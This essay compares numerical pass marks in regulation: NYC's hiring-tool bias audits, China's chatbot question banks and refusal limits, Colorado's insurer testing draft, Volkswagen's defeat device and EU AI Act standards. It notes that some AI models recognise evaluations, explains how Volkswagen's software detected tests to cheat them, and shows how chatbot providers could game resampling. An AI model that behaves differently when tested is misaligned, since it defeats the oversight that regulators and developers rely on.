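The City Council started in 2020 with a bill that would have required vendors to provide bias audits before selling hiring software, according to Maurer (2020), in *New York City Considers Regulating AI Hiring Tools*. Civil rights groups thought the bill was too weak. NYCLU (2020), the New York affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union, testified that it would "give cover to vendors" of discriminatory systems. A coalition letter, S.T.O.P.'s *Int. 1894-2020* (2020), asked the Council to make employers and vendors fix disparate impacts as well as measure them. In a February 2021 letter posted by CDT (2021), twenty groups asked the Council to protect disabled applicants too.

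The Council passed the bill on November 10, 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. The statute requires "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", which "shall include but not be limited to" testing for disparate impact on the race, ethnicity and sex categories that employers already report to the EEOC. It does not require anyone to fix a biased tool, and it does not mention disability.

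The Council also moved the duty from vendors to employers. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to the city's limited jurisdiction, since few developers are based there. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, a phrase that people interviewed for the paper described as a last-minute addition.

### Two drafts and a final rule

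DCWP had to decide which tools the law covered, what auditors should calculate and on what data, who counted as independent, and what employers had to publish. It proposed its first answers in September 2022 in the *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022). It issued a second draft that December and adopted the final rule in April 2023.

| Open term | Statute | First draft | Second draft | Final rule |
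|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered tools | Must "substantially assist or replace" discretion | Score is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules or modifies a conclusion | "Or modify" deleted | Same test, but more kinds of software count as machine learning |
| Calculation for tools that score | None | Compares average scores | Compares shares above the median | Same |
| Groups | Race, ethnicity and sex | Combinations of race and sex, shown in an example | Race, sex and combinations, each required | Auditor may omit ratios for groups under 2% of the data |
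| Data | None | Not specified | Records of real use, or test data if there are too few | Same, with examples |
| Independence | "Independent auditor" | Not involved in using or developing the tool | Also no job with, or financial interest in, the employer or vendor | Same |
| Publication | Summary of results | Selection rates and impact ratios | Adds the source of the data | Adds the number of people, including those of unknown race or sex |

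The first draft could have let vendors audit their own products. In its example, an employer asks the vendor for an audit and the vendor performs it. Mike Fetzer pointed out, in comments DCWP posted online, that a vendor seemed able to comply by using a different team from the one that built the tool. The December draft ruled this out. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce then asked DCWP to restore the original definition, in a letter included in *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023). The Chamber argued that the new definition would raise costs and that, without universal standards for outside auditors, nobody could be sure their methods were valid. DCWP kept the stricter wording.

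Several other changes match requests in the first round of comments. The NYCLU asked DCWP to clarify that employers need a new audit every year and to require them to disclose where the data came from, and the December draft did both. Holistic AI, a company that audits AI systems, asked whether auditors had to analyse combinations of race and sex, and DCWP made this compulsory. HireVue, which sells video-interview software, wanted its customers to rely on an audit of its product instead of each commissioning their own. DCWP allowed employers to share an audit if they contributed their own data or had never used the tool.

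Commenters also worried about small groups. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women (41.2%) and 52.2% of white men, for an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more of those women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The final rule lets auditors leave a group out of the ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In the example, which has 2,571 applicants, an auditor could omit three of the fourteen combinations of race and sex. The employer must still publish the number of applicants in an omitted group and their selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio with one division.

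DCWP gave few reasons for these changes. It attributed them to "various issues raised in the comments" and described most of them as clarifications. It said it had changed the definition of covered tools "to ensure greater focus", without explaining how the earlier definition lacked focus. Agency procedure is supposed to make the reasoning behind a rule public, but here it mostly showed what had changed, so readers have to infer the reasons by comparing the drafts with the comments.

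### Calculating the ratio

For a tool that selects people, the auditor compares selection rates, as under the federal Guidelines. In DCWP's example, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. The auditor then repeats the calculation for race and for combinations of race and sex.

Many tools instead give each applicant a score and let the employer choose the cutoff. The first draft compared groups' average scores. In its example, white men averaged 86 points and Hispanic women 47, for a ratio of 0.55. But a ratio of averages depends on where the scale starts. If the vendor added 100 points to every score, nobody's rank would change, but the ratio would rise to 147/186, or 0.79. Holistic AI raised a different objection, that an average is not very informative if a few scores are extreme or the scores form two clusters.

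Under the final rule, the auditor:

1. finds the median score of everyone in the sample;
2. calculates the share of each group that scored above it, which the rule calls the scoring rate;
3. divides each group's scoring rate by the highest one.

Adding 100 points to every score no longer changes the ratios. In DCWP's example of a tool that rates "culture fit", 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82.

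The new method records only whether each person scored above the median, which can be misleading. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply and that half of each group score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the published audit would show an impact ratio of 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 14 from the first group and 6 from the second, the selection rates are 14% and 6%, and the ratio between them is 0.43.

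The ratio can also show a disparity when the employer's decisions produce none. If two groups are the same size, and 60 people in one and 40 in the other score above the median, the ratio is 0.67. But if the employer rejects only the 20 lowest scorers, and 10 come from each group, it rejects both groups at the same rate.

Employers with many applicants are more likely to have the first problem, because they select from near the top of the ranking. NYU Langone Health told DCWP that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in a year, or about 29 for each position. At that ratio, ranking in the top half is a poor predictor of getting the job.

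In October 2022 the NYCLU warned DCWP that a tool may show no disparate impact at one cutoff and a clear one at another. It asked DCWP to bar employers from using a tool in a way materially different from how the auditor had tested it, but the final rule has no such provision. The following January, in a comment listed on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), Holistic AI warned that scores in two clusters could make the median method misleading too.

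Filippi and colleagues (2023), researchers at Holistic AI, examined both the average and the median methods in *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics*. According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), they proposed alternatives meant to be less sensitive to the shape of the score distribution and to take better account of cutoffs.

A simple way to account for cutoffs would be to calculate the ratio at several of them. In the example with 200 applicants, the auditor would report 1.0 for the top half and 0.43 for the top tenth. Using the cutoff the employer actually applied would be even more informative. But a vendor that shares one audit among hundreds of customers can't easily do this, because each customer may use a different cutoff.

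### What the rule leaves out

The rule has no pass mark. In DCWP's culture-fit example, 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. The groups are tiny, but DCWP offers the example as a model audit, and the employer could keep using the tool. The statute bans only the use of unaudited tools, so DCWP would have had trouble adding a ban on tools with bad results. Jiahao Chen, who runs an auditing consultancy, urged DCWP not to adopt any threshold because he considered the four-fifths figure arbitrary. Nine of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed called the four-fifths rule a flawed target but said they had to address it to satisfy clients.

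Auditors don't have to examine age or disability. The NYCLU asked DCWP to add them, and the words "not be limited to" in the statute arguably gave it room to do so, but the data would have been hard to get. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told DCWP that people may not feel comfortable disclosing a disability, and Chen noted that those who decline to answer are not a random sample. Data on race and sex were easier to get because employers already report them to the federal government.

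The rule also doesn't require auditors to check whether a tool predicts job performance. A tool that picked people at random would have ratios close to 1.0 in a large sample, and so would one that measured something irrelevant to the job but equally common in every group. The NYCLU wanted auditors to examine whether a tool measures traits the job requires and whether its methods are scientifically valid. Parity, an auditing company, told DCWP that vendors had approached it with pseudo-scientific tools whose audit reports might look fairer than those of better products. The federal Guidelines don't require validation of a tool with no adverse impact either, but New York doesn't require it even when the ratio is 0.33.

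Employers and auditors also have considerable freedom to decide what to audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rule doesn't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. Parity warned that a hiring manager keen on diversity could offset a tool's bias, so that it wouldn't show in the figures.

Combining different jobs can hide bias too. Suppose 900 men and 900 women apply for nursing jobs and a tool selects half of each. Another 100 men and 100 women apply for engineering jobs, and it selects 50 of the men and 10 of the women. The ratio for engineering is 0.20, but the ratio for both jobs together is 0.92.

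### Finding the data

The rule requires audits to use "historical data", which are records of how the tool assessed real applicants or employees. An auditor may use other data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit". The phrase is odd because statistical significance is a property of a difference between groups, not of an audit. An auditor with a million records would find nothing significant if there were no gap between groups. DCWP presumably meant that the sample should be large enough, but it gave no minimum size. In January 2023 the Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, asked whether DCWP would define sufficient data or leave it to the auditor. The final rule added examples of when employers could pool their data but did not define how much data was sufficient.

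Getting the data was the larger difficulty. The law made employers responsible for the audits, but vendors often held the scores, and sometimes nobody had recorded the applicants' race or sex. Parity told DCWP that vendors avoided collecting such data, partly to comply with privacy laws, and that few people respond when a company asks for it later.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. One said that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles to complying with the law, and two others said that non-disclosure agreements had blocked access to data. Some clients believed that bias was impossible because they had never recorded race or sex. Auditors reported that people were still guessing applicants' race and sex from their names, although the city doesn't allow it. One client with no data on sex assumed that its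 applicants were half men and half women, like the national population.

The auditors also had a lot of discretion over which records to use. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another said that DCWP's switch from averages to medians caused delays and extra work.

These interviews show what can go wrong but not how often it does. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some auditors who had published audits declined. Many interviewees sell auditing or related services, so they had a commercial interest in clearer rules and better access to data. Their complaints about data are still credible, since vendors and auditors had told DCWP much the same before the rule took effect.

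### Testing the claim of capture

Groves and colleagues conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. The definition is narrow. If an employer gives equal weight to a software score and an interview, the score does not outweigh every other factor, so the law applies only if the employer uses the score to overrule a conclusion. The NYCLU pointed out that if an employer gave two AI tools equal weight, neither would be covered.

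To support their conclusion, Groves and colleagues analysed 46 comments from January 2023 and found vendors pressing for narrower definitions. Some of their interviewees who knew how the law was drafted also blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers. (Some of the paper's authors had themselves submitted comments to DCWP, on the civil society side.)

The dates complicate this account, because the September 2022 draft already contained most of the narrow definition before DCWP asked for public comments on the rule. Firms may have lobbied the Council or DCWP before then, but the evidence for that comes from the recollections of anonymous interviewees.

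The drafts do contain one change in the firms' favour. The September draft covered tools whose scores "overrule or modify" a conclusion, and in December DCWP deleted "or modify". A recruiter who moves a candidate from third place to eighth after seeing a score has modified a conclusion but perhaps not overruled one. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, asked DCWP to restore the words, and DCWP did not. The deletion benefited employers and weakened the law, but DCWP had a plausible innocent reason to make it. Almost any score a recruiter sees might modify an opinion, and the Council had limited the law to tools that "substantially" assist. DCWP never made this argument publicly, so it's hard to know whether this was its reason.

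In other decisions, DCWP went against what firms wanted. It refused the Chamber of Commerce's request to cover only tools that employers rely on exclusively. Fetzer had asked for a narrower definition of machine learning, but the final rule widened it by removing a requirement that developers had refined the tool with cross-validation or with training and testing data, as the law firm Proskauer noted. DCWP also kept the strict definition of an independent auditor.

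Most of the rule's other weaknesses can be explained without lobbying of DCWP. The statute itself puts the duty on employers and attaches no consequence to a bad result. The difficulty of getting data helps explain why the rule focuses on race and sex and lets employers share audits, since a small employer could rarely calculate a meaningful ratio from its own applicants.

DCWP also knew little about the subject. Its commissioner told the Council in 2025 that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She had an interest in excusing her department, whose enforcement the State Comptroller called "ineffective" later that year, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).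 But her account is consistent with the rule, which borrowed its ratio and categories from federal agencies.

An agency without expertise relies on outsiders for information, and DCWP heard very little from job seekers. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, complained in October 2022 that vendors, employers and companies hoping to sell audits had dominated the discussion. Groves and colleagues found that labour unions and other labour rights groups were also poorly represented in the January comments. This imbalance could have produced a rule that suited firms even if no firm had pressed for a particular wording.

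The narrow definition of covered tools is therefore the only part of the rule with a reasonable case for regulatory capture, and that case is incomplete. DCWP's letters and meeting records from before September 2022 would be better evidence than the published comments, because most of the definition was written by then.

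## Setting numerical pass marks: chatbots, life insurance and car emissions

New York City's bias audits have no pass mark. Chinese officials set several for chatbots, including limits on how often a chatbot may give a forbidden answer or refuse a harmless question. Colorado insurance officials drafted equally exact marks for life insurers but have not adopted them. Carmakers have had to meet numerical emissions limits for decades, and some Volkswagen diesel cars met theirs because their software detected the test and reduced emissions during it.

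### China's question banks

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI. Article 17 requires a "security assessment" of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, but doesn't set out how to do one. Seven months later TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a method in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, a European standards project in China, described the document as a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. Under these requirements, a provider registering its service with the authorities should assess it by the document's methods and submit the report. The provider may do the assessment itself or hire someone.

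A revised version became national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025 and was published in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but it supports the registration process, so a provider would need a good reason to ignore it.

The 2025 standard names 41 drafting organisations, more than half of them companies. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped write the test for their own chatbots. The other drafters include universities, the national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

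Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, individual rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. A provider checks the chatbot's answers in three ways.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
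|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions to refuse | 500, covering the 17 core-values and discrimination risks | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500, on subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

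The 2024 document required software to check two samples of 1,000, one with keywords and one with a classification model. Both documents also set pass marks for training data. A developer must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and people who check at least 4,000 items should find at least 96% of them acceptable.

The numbers became less binding between the two versions. In 2024 the samples and pass marks were requirements, and only the sizes of the question banks were recommendations. The 2025 standard keeps the 90% mark in its main text but moves the sample sizes and refusal rates to an appendix marked "for reference". Under the 2024 document, providers also had to act against users who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard replaces these figures with "a certain number of times".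 Both changes suit the companies on the drafting list, but neither document explains them, and the drafters may have moved the sample sizes and refusal rates to leave room for better methods.

### One chatbot's assessment

Suppose a company tests its chatbot by the 2025 methods. People read 1,000 answers and find a listed risk in 93, so 90.7% are acceptable. Software checks 1,000 answers and flags 82, so 91.8% are acceptable. Both results pass. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%), which also passes. But it refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer (6%), which is over the limit of 15. Under the appendix, missing one pass mark makes the chatbot's output non-compliant, so it fails because it refuses too many questions it should answer.

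The company makes the chatbot less cautious. It now wrongly refuses only 12 questions, but it also refuses only 284 of the ones it should (94.7%), one short of the mark, so it fails again. After more tuning the figures are 14 and 287, and it passes. (Under the 2024 document, the failed versions would have "partially met" the requirements, and the company would have had to explain the shortfall and its plan to fix it.)

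Setting two refusal limits was good design. With only the first, a provider could pass by having its chatbot refuse everything. The second also serves a political purpose, because it keeps a chatbot from avoiding questions about China's political system, and the answers still can't contain any of the listed risks.

The 90% mark pools all 31 risks, so a chatbot can pass even if it gets every question about one risk wrong. A bank of 2,000 questions can include as few as 50 about promoting terrorism. A chatbot that got all 50 wrong and everything else right would score about 97.5%. It would probably pass the refusal test too, since as few as 20 of that test's 500 questions can be about terrorism. This chatbot would fail if each risk had its own pass mark, but a sample of 1,000 might include only 25 questions on a given risk, too few for a reliable result.

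The minimum sample sizes would rule out a test as small as Firm A's 100 prompts, but providers write their own questions and could still choose easy ones.

A provider that assesses itself can also draw a new sample after failing, because the test method sets a minimum sample size but no limit on the number of draws. Suppose its chatbot would wrongly refuse 30 of the 500 questions in the bank, or 6%. About one time in six, a random sample of 300 would contain 15 or fewer of those questions, and the chatbot would pass. A provider that drew three samples would have roughly a 40% chance of at least one pass.

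Both documents recommend updating the questions at least monthly, which should limit leaks into training data. However, the 2025 standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it, and it doesn't require them to keep that bank separate from the one used in the assessment. An editor's note to the English translation says that competition in the Chinese AI industry makes it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

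### Colorado's test for life insurers

Colorado's 2021 law SB 21-169, *Concerning Protecting Consumers from Unfair Discrimination in Insurance Practices*, bars insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit scores and purchasing habits, in a way that unfairly discriminates. It is separate from the state's general AI law. Under SB 21-169, the use of data is unfairly discriminatory if the data correlate with race or another protected characteristic, their use produces a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, and the outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including losses and costs. The legislature told the insurance commissioner to write rules on how insurers could show that they had tested for such discrimination.

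The state's Division of Insurance hired ORCAA, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm, to help, as it announced in the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Division of Insurance Partners with ORCAA to Protect Colorado Insurance Consumers* (2022). It released a draft rule for life insurers in late September 2023 and gave the public about a month to comment, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). The statute names nine characteristics, but the draft, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, covers only race and ethnicity. An insurer that used outside data would:

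1. estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address;
2. use a regression to compare approval rates for Hispanic, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with those for White applicants, with the option of adjusting for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use;
3. stop if the difference was not statistically significant (a p-value below 0.05) or was smaller than five percentage points;
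4. otherwise run two more regressions on all its variables, one with estimated race and one without, and treat any outside variable whose coefficient differed between them as unfairly discriminatory.

A parallel test covered premiums per $1,000 of cover, with a threshold of 5% above the average for all policies. The insurer would have to correct any discrimination it found and report to the Division every year. The statute makes such reports confidential.

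Step 3 tests both statistical significance and the size of the gap, unlike DCWP's ratio. But it is easier for small insurers to pass. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of 1,000 White applicants and 84% of 50 Black applicants. Ignoring the adjustments, the p-value is about 0.17, so testing stops. An insurer with the same approval rates and 20 times as many applicants would have to go on to step 4. The threshold for the size of the gap can also miss large relative differences in rejection rates, as the four-fifths rule does. An insurer that rejected 5% of White applicants and 9.5% of Black applicants would pass.

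Step 4 has the opposite fault, because it sets no threshold. Adding race to a regression usually changes the other coefficients at least slightly, and under the draft a change from 0.412 to 0.411 would be enough to fail a variable. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) warned the Division that adding variables could by itself cause an insurer to fail the test. It also asked why insurers could not adjust for health history in the earlier steps. The draft omits the last part of the statutory definition, since no step compares a variable's effect on applicants with how well it predicts losses.

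### A cutoff applied to estimated race

Life insurers often don't know their applicants' race, and SB 21-169 doesn't require them to ask. The draft therefore relies on a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which multiplies three quantities for each racial group and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race).

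Suppose 70% of people with the applicant's surname are White and 30% are Black, and the applicant's first name is equally common in both groups. If one in 10,000 White people and five in 10,000 Black people live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the weights are 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.5/2.2, or 68%.

These estimates are often wrong, and more often for some groups than others. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) compared them with the self-reported race of more than 38 million voters in six southern states. BIFSG was right for 90.6% of White women, 79.0% of Hispanic women and 55.2% of Asian women. It was right more often for Hispanic and Asian men, largely because many women take a husband's surname. In North Carolina, BIFSG correctly classified only 10.9% of Hispanic women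 who had changed their surname and shared it with a partner of another race. When Dasanaike used their previous surnames, the figure rose to 50.6%. Error rates in Colorado may differ because its population is different.

The errors mix the groups the regression is supposed to compare. Suppose an insurer really approves 90% of White applicants and 83% of Black applicants, a gap of seven points. If a quarter of the people classified as Black are actually White, and 5% of those classified as White are actually Black, the approval rates will appear to be 89.65% for White applicants and 84.75% for Black applicants. The measured gap is then 4.9 points, so the insurer passes.

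This example assumes that misclassified people are approved as often as everyone else in their true group. But *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026), which linked North Carolina voters to car insurance premiums by postal area, found that errors in estimated race varied with an area's racial composition and economic conditions, and were related to the prices themselves. Estimated race could therefore make a gap look larger or smaller. *STRATA* (2025) cites research on small-business lending in which such errors distorted measured approval gaps by up to 43%. If the errors always shrank the gap, the Division could compensate by lowering its threshold. Because they can also widen it, a five-point cutoff would probably clear some insurers that discriminate and flag some that don't.

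The actuaries pointed out that insurers could also get different answers from the same method, depending on which census they used and whether they assigned each person a single race or a set of probabilities. A stricter specification would make insurers' results easier to compare, but it wouldn't make the estimates more accurate.

### Five years without a testing rule

The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, called Colorado's approach "extremely prescriptive" when the Division proposed an earlier rule on how insurers should manage their data and models (Morelli, in *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*). In June 2024 the Council presented its own version of the testing rule. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) welcomed the freedom this version gave insurers to choose how to infer race, but doubted that every insurer had enough Colorado applicants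 for a statistically significant result. In a letter that September, the Academy (2024) added that premiums were generally a poor outcome to test, because many factors outside the models affect them.

The Division has not adopted either version. It did adopt the rule on managing data and models, and in 2025 extended it from life insurers to car and health insurers (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*, 2025). That rule requires insurers to describe their quantitative testing in an annual report, but they have no approved test to describe. The Division waived the testing description for the 2024 and 2025 reports and said it would expect it in later ones (Colorado Division of Insurance, *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, 2025). In June 2026 it extended the waiver until it adopts a testing rule (ResourcePro, *Colorado Amended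 Bulletin B-10.004*).

The technical objections were serious enough to explain the delay without regulatory capture, although the delay benefits insurers and their trade association asked for something different from the Division's draft. Later research has strengthened the objection about estimated race. The draft's precision also exposed it to criticism, because everyone could see the five-point threshold and work out who would fail. By contrast, DCWP's rule in New York, which nobody could fail, took effect within two years of the statute.

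### Volkswagen and the fixed driving cycle

Car regulators set enforceable emissions limits long ago, but they tested cars against them in a laboratory. In the American test, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds for about 11 miles. The European test used until 2017 lasted just under 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and an average speed of 34 kilometres per hour. Because every car follows the same pattern, results can be compared between cars and repeated in another laboratory. The pattern is public, so engineers know exactly what the car will have to do.

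Volkswagen used this knowledge to cheat. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), software in its diesel cars monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The steering wheel's position helped the software detect a test because nobody steers a car on rollers. When the readings matched the official test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Such software is a "defeat device", which US law bans.

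Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014, after the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired them to measure how clean American diesels were in ordinary use. They drove three cars around California with portable instruments on board, and took one, a Volkswagen Passat, to Seattle and back. The Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The third car, from another manufacturer, was generally at or below the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers at California's state laboratory.

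Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator retested the cars and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. It said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software used in the deception.

The numerical limit made the cheating much easier to prove, although it did not prevent it. The engineers could compare the road results with a legal figure, and a thirty-fold excess was hard to dispute. If the law had required only "appropriate" control of emissions, Volkswagen could have argued that its cars struck a reasonable balance between pollution, fuel use and engine wear.

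### Legal optimisation in Europe

Most of the gap between laboratory and road emissions in Europe arose without secret software. The ICCT compared carmakers' official figures for carbon dioxide with fuel records from drivers and leasing companies. Real emissions exceeded the official ones by about 9% for new cars in 2001 and 42% in 2015. Carmakers could legally test at the warm end of the permitted temperature range, start with a fully charged battery and declare a figure up to 4% below the one they measured. They had a growing reason to use these allowances because the EU set binding targets for their average emissions and national governments taxed cars on the official figure.

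Official average emissions for new cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to about 120 in 2015, a drop of 29%. Adding the ICCT's gap to each figure gives roughly 185 and 170, a drop of only 8%. The way the test was carried out had changed while its text stayed much the same, and a government that looked only at the official results would have thought its policy was working well.

Diesel cars did worse on nitrogen oxides. In 2014 the ICCT estimated that cars built to Europe's newest limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre emitted about seven times that much on the road.

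### Testing on public roads

In September 2017 the EU began to replace the old laboratory test with a longer and faster one, and added a test on public roads. In the road test, a car carries portable instruments for 90 to 120 minutes while driving in towns, in the country and on motorways. Traffic, hills and weather differ from one trip to the next, so software can't recognise the test by matching the drive to a known pattern. Some AI models can also recognise when they are being evaluated, which is a reason to vary their tests too.

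Varying the test made the results less repeatable, so officials had to decide how much to allow for this. In October 2015, weeks after the Volkswagen scandal broke, national governments agreed that new diesel models could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, which was looser than the European Commission had proposed. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to change a limit set by the legislature. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue, without deciding whether the Commission had that power. By then the EU had tightened the allowance to 1.43 times the limit, and it later cut this to 1.1.

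In roadside measurements, diesels approved under the road test were much cleaner than the previous generation. Some of the improvement probably came from better equipment that carmakers were already introducing, but the road test gave them a reason to keep that equipment running outside the laboratory.

The road test has boundaries too, including limits on temperature and altitude, and carmakers can still design for them. The software update that Volkswagen installed in Europe after the scandal kept nitrogen oxides within the limit only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this was also a defeat device. EU law allows an exception to protect the engine from damage, but the court held that this exception couldn't cover software that would be active for most of the year. Enforcing the numerical limit therefore still required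 a general ban on defeating the test and a court to interpret that ban.

Europe has kept the laboratory test, which remains the fairest way to compare two cars, and now checks its results against fuel use on the road. Since 2021, new cars have had to record their fuel consumption. In 2024 the Commission reported that carbon dioxide emissions from petrol and diesel cars on the road were about a fifth higher than their official figures. Emissions from plug-in hybrids were about three and a half times their official figures, mainly because owners charged them less often than the test assumed. For models approved from 2025, the official calculation assumes that plug-in hybrids drive less on electricity.

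## Handing the details to standards bodies: the EU AI Act

EU legislators wrote the emissions limit for cars into the law as a number, but for AI they described in general terms what high-risk systems must achieve and relied on private standards bodies for the technical detail. The EU has used this method for many products since 1985, under its New Approach policy. A law on toys or lifts states "essential requirements", and engineers write standards that explain how to meet them. The AI Act extends the method from safety to fundamental rights, which the European Commission (2025) conceded "might appear as a new challenge". The standards were not ready in time, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months.

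### How a standard gets legal force

The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.
2. The Commission asks standards bodies to write matching standards. It sent its first request in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and a revised one in 2025. Both went to CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies.
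3. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national body, and the national bodies then vote on it.
4. The Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A provider (roughly, the company that puts the AI system on the market) that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

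National governments and the European Parliament can still object after step 4, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

The presumption spares a company from having to persuade a regulator that its own reading of words like "appropriate" is correct. Proving compliance in some other way is riskier, so most companies will probably treat the standards as the working text of the law. (The Act's duties for general-purpose models follow a separate route, through a code of practice.)

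### What "appropriate" accuracy leaves open

Article 9 lets providers choose their own metrics and thresholds, but they must define them before testing, and the choices must be "appropriate to the intended purpose". Defining the metrics in advance makes it harder for a company to try several and report the most flattering one. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare to users.

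For example, a developer might test essay-marking software on 1,000 exam essays that a human examiner has already marked out of 20, with a pass mark of 10. The software comes within one mark of the examiner on 950 of them, so the developer could declare an accuracy of 95%. But the examiner gave 100 of the essays exactly 10, and the software gave 40 of those a 9. If it made no other pass-or-fail mistakes, it got 96% of those decisions right overall, but only 60% for students on the borderline.

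All three figures are correct for the same test. A student who was wrongly failed would care about the third, but a regulator would struggle to show that the first was not "appropriate".

JTC 21 could settle the matter by requiring a score of, say, 90% on the third measure, but that would be difficult in a standard meant for every high-risk use, from exam marking to border control, because no single measure or score suits them all. A general standard is more likely to explain how providers should choose and justify a measure than to specify one.

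The Commission's review criteria, by contrast, call for wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices" and for reproducible tests that demonstrate compliance objectively. When about a dozen officials checked all of JTC 21's drafts against these criteria in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of technical detail.

### A standard for the company rather than the product

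JTC 21's quality management standard, EN 18286, appears to be the first to have completed the process. *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, a guide from the German data-protection site Dr. Datenschutz, reports that the standards bodies published it in the summer of 2026. On October 19 the Commission announced that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). In February the Commission had said that it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act.

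EN 18286 covers Article 17, which requires a provider to run a quality management system, meaning a documented set of policies and procedures. Among other things, the provider must set out:

- its strategy for complying with the Act;
- how it designs the system and controls changes to it;
- which tests it runs before, during and after development, and how often;
- how it collects, labels and stores data;
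- how it monitors the system after sale and reports serious incidents;
- who in the company is responsible for each of these tasks.

These requirements concern processes, not outcomes. The developer of the exam software could meet the testing requirement with a written procedure for running 1,000 essays through the software before each release and comparing the results with a threshold. Article 17 doesn't set that threshold, so a competitor with the same procedure and a much lower threshold could have an equally valid quality management system.

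The written procedure still has some value. If the developer has promised not to release a version that scores below 95%, an inspector can use the test records to check whether it kept that promise. An inspector who looks only at the quality management system will learn whether the company follows its own procedures, but may learn little about whether the software marks essays fairly. EN 18286 doesn't cover Articles 9 and 15, so the developer needs other standards for a presumption of conformity on testing or accuracy.

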